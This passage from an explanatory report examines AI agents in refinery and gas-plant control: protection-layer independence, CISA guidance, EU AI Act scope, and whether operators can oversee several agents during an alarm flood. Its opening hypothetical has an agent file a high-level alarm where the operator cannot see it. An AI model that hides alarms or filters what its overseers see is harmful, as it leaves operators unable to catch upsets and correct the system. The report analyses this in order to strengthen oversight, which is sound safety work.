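The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an agent raises the drum's feed because it wrongly believes that the outlet has spare capacity, and the level rises. The same agent also sorts the alarms. Because of the same wrong belief, it expects the rise to be temporary and files the high-level alarm under "feed increase in progress", where the operator doesn't see it. The chance that the operator fails, given this upset, is therefore close to 1, however low it is on other days.

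If half of the agent's upsets went this way and the operator failed in one in 10 of the rest, the overall failure chance would be 0.55, more than five times the usual credit of 0.1. The plant can't claim that credit without evidence that the agent's control errors and alarm errors are unrelated, which would be hard to show when both tasks use the same model and data.

Safety engineers already apply this reasoning to ordinary control systems. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* explains that an alarm must not use sensors, networks or other hardware involved in causing the upset. It calls for particular care when the control system both causes the upset and manages the alarm. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, IEC 61511 treats any failure or deviation that moves the process towards a hazardous state as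 a possible initiating event, and human error can easily qualify. A wrong setpoint from an agent would seem to qualify too. The British edition of IEC 61511 that HSE cites dates from 2017, before language-model agents, so a plant has to apply the standard's general tests to these agents.

Every alarm that counts as a protection layer needs its own sensor and a route to the operator that no agent can filter, delay or reprioritise. Agents can still group the other alarms.

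Even with separate wiring, the operator isn't an independent check. In advisory mode, the person who approved the bad feed increase also has to respond to the alarm, and may dismiss it as an expected result. Similarly, an operator at Toledo shelved the high-level alarms on a tower that the operators were filling on purpose. A second person who had not approved the change would be more independent.

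The best argument for accepting some loss of independence is that a good agent prevents upsets, but it must prevent enough of them to offset that loss. In the example, if the agent makes the operator certain to fail in the upsets it doesn't prevent, it must prevent 90% of all upsets to keep the accident rate from rising. If it prevents only half, the accident rate is 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the rate without the agent.

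To count the agent itself as a protection layer, the plant would have to keep it separate from whatever caused the upset and prove its failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than one time in 10, the plant would need 29 successes in a row on independent, realistic upsets. For one in 100, it would need 299. Alhazmi's agent had 15 rescues, from five scenarios. At one upset every 10 years, a plant would not collect enough cases in service, so the evidence would have to come from a simulator good enough to trust.

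### What the cybersecurity agencies advise

The most direct official advice on AI in control systems is the CISA guidance of 3 December 2025. It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. BP and other companies contributed to it. The guidance is voluntary.

CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. They also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Alhazmi's agent acts without approval, which seems to conflict with the advice about human oversight. It may also conflict with the advice about safety decisions, depending on what counts as one. Cutting production to avoid a trip is arguably ordinary control, because the SIS still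 triggers any trip, but it also affects how often the SIS has to act.

The agencies want plants to set thresholds at which they stop using the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. These options are very different in an upset, because conventional automation can take over 13 valves at once, if it was ever able to run them, but a person can't. At Yokkaichi, returning to normal operation means adjusting the valves by hand. The agencies recognise that operators may lose manual skills by relying on AI, and they advise training to maintain those skills.

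The agencies also treat false alarms as a safety problem because AI alarm errors can distract operators and lead to further human error. They say plants should compare the number of false positives with the base rate of true ones, a comparison the vendors leave out of their accounts of early warnings. But the guidance gives no figure for how many AI messages or approvals one operator can handle. The agencies ask for human involvement especially in critical actions, and a plant that required approval for every action could overload the operator.

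### Which plants the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight by law, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. One route into that class covers safety components in certain critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, spell out which sectors count:

| Type of plant | Covered by the critical-infrastructure route? |
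|---|---|
| Natural gas treatment or liquefied natural gas | Yes, if the operating company is a designated critical entity |
| Electricity generation | Yes, on the same condition, apart from nuclear-specific parts |
| Drinking water or waste water | Yes, on the same condition |
| Oil refinery | No |
| Hydrogen production | No |
| Chemical works | Not among the listed sectors |

A designated critical entity is an organisation that an EU member state has identified as critical under a separate law on resilience. If the plants described earlier were in the EU, this part of the Act could cover Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, but not the refineries at Toledo and Kawasaki or the butadiene plant at Yokkaichi. It concerns the supply of essential services, and refineries are excluded because the listed supplies don't include oil, not because of how dangerous they are.

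The AI also has to be a safety component. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition, so that a component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for optimisation or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent sold to save steam could therefore still be high-risk, depending on what happens when it fails.

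Under the Commission's draft, the assessment should take account of any backup system that could prevent the harm. A supplier could argue that an agent with an SIS beneath it is not a safety component, because the SIS would stop any accident. But the SIS in the example above fails one time in 100, and the operator is supposed to deal with most upsets before they reach it.

In one of the European Commission's examples, AI warns a grid control centre of a coming outage and the operator decides what to do. The Commission says this is not high-risk, partly because a wrong warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks the operator's workload, which CISA and its partners list as a risk. In another of the Commission's examples, AI detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary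 by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists this use as high-risk. An agent that advises an operator during an upset could resemble either example.

The Act also covers AI that is a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws, so a plant outside the listed sectors may still fall under it. The July regulation removed machinery from the Act's main requirements, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

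None of these duties applies yet. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system in service before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A gas company that installed an agent in November 2027 might never have to meet the oversight duty, depending largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant design change. Vyas and colleagues point out that cloud providers may change their models without notice, so a company could make such a change without knowing it.

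The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

### Does an operator in a flood count as oversight?

Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people assigned to this have to be able to monitor and override the system, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system in a safe state. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26(2) requires the company using the AI to assign people with competence, training and authority, but does not list time as a requirement.

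The operator with four agents in the earlier example spends a fifth of a quiet hour on reviews, but in an upset, reviews and alarms together require about 1.7 times the time available.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Quiet hour | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the agents and spot anomalies | Probably | No, with 1.7 times as much work as time |
| Interpret their output | Yes, at 3 minutes a proposal | Only for some proposals |
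| Stay aware of automation bias | Probably | Aware, perhaps, but without time to check |
| Override a proposal | Yes | Only if the operator notices that it is wrong |
| Stop an agent in a safe state | Yes | Only if the plant has a safe fallback ready |

Pressing a stop button takes a second, but stopping an agent that runs 13 valves leaves them to someone who is already overloaded. The plant therefore meets the stop requirement only if the valves switch to conventional control or the unit moves to a prepared state. The operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest that authority matters as well.

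At the busiest times, the operator would face 72 minutes of review an hour, because each of the four suppliers' agents needs 18. Each supplier could still argue that it has met the Act's requirement to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", since its agent comes with clear displays, training material and a stop button, and an operator can review that agent's work within the hour. Suppliers can't easily prevent the overload, because they don't know what else is on the console.

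The wording of Article 14 supports a stricter reading. An upset is part of the period in which the agent is in use, and the oversight measures have to suit the "context of use", which in a refinery or gas plant includes alarm floods. On that reading, assigning a trained person is necessary but not enough, and a plant doesn't have effective oversight during a flood if its operator can't review proposals. This seems the better interpretation, but no court will have had to decide the question before the duty takes effect.

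A plant could test how well its operators oversee its agents without waiting for a court case. It could replay the worst hour from its alarm log on a training simulator, with every agent running, and mix harmful proposals in with the good ones. It would then count how many harmful proposals the operators reject before the deadline. Twenty-nine rejections in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the operators catch at least 90% of them. The plant should also have operators stop an agent at the peak of the flood and check what state the process ends up in.

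If the operators fail, a better display might help, but the plant may need to change the job. It could bring in a second person during upsets only to supervise the agents, although that person would have to arrive within minutes and already know what the plant was doing. It could give each operator fewer agents, which would undo some of the staffing savings that vendors promise. Or it could have the agents stop asking for approval once the shared message budget runs out and instead move their units to prepared states that engineers have tested.
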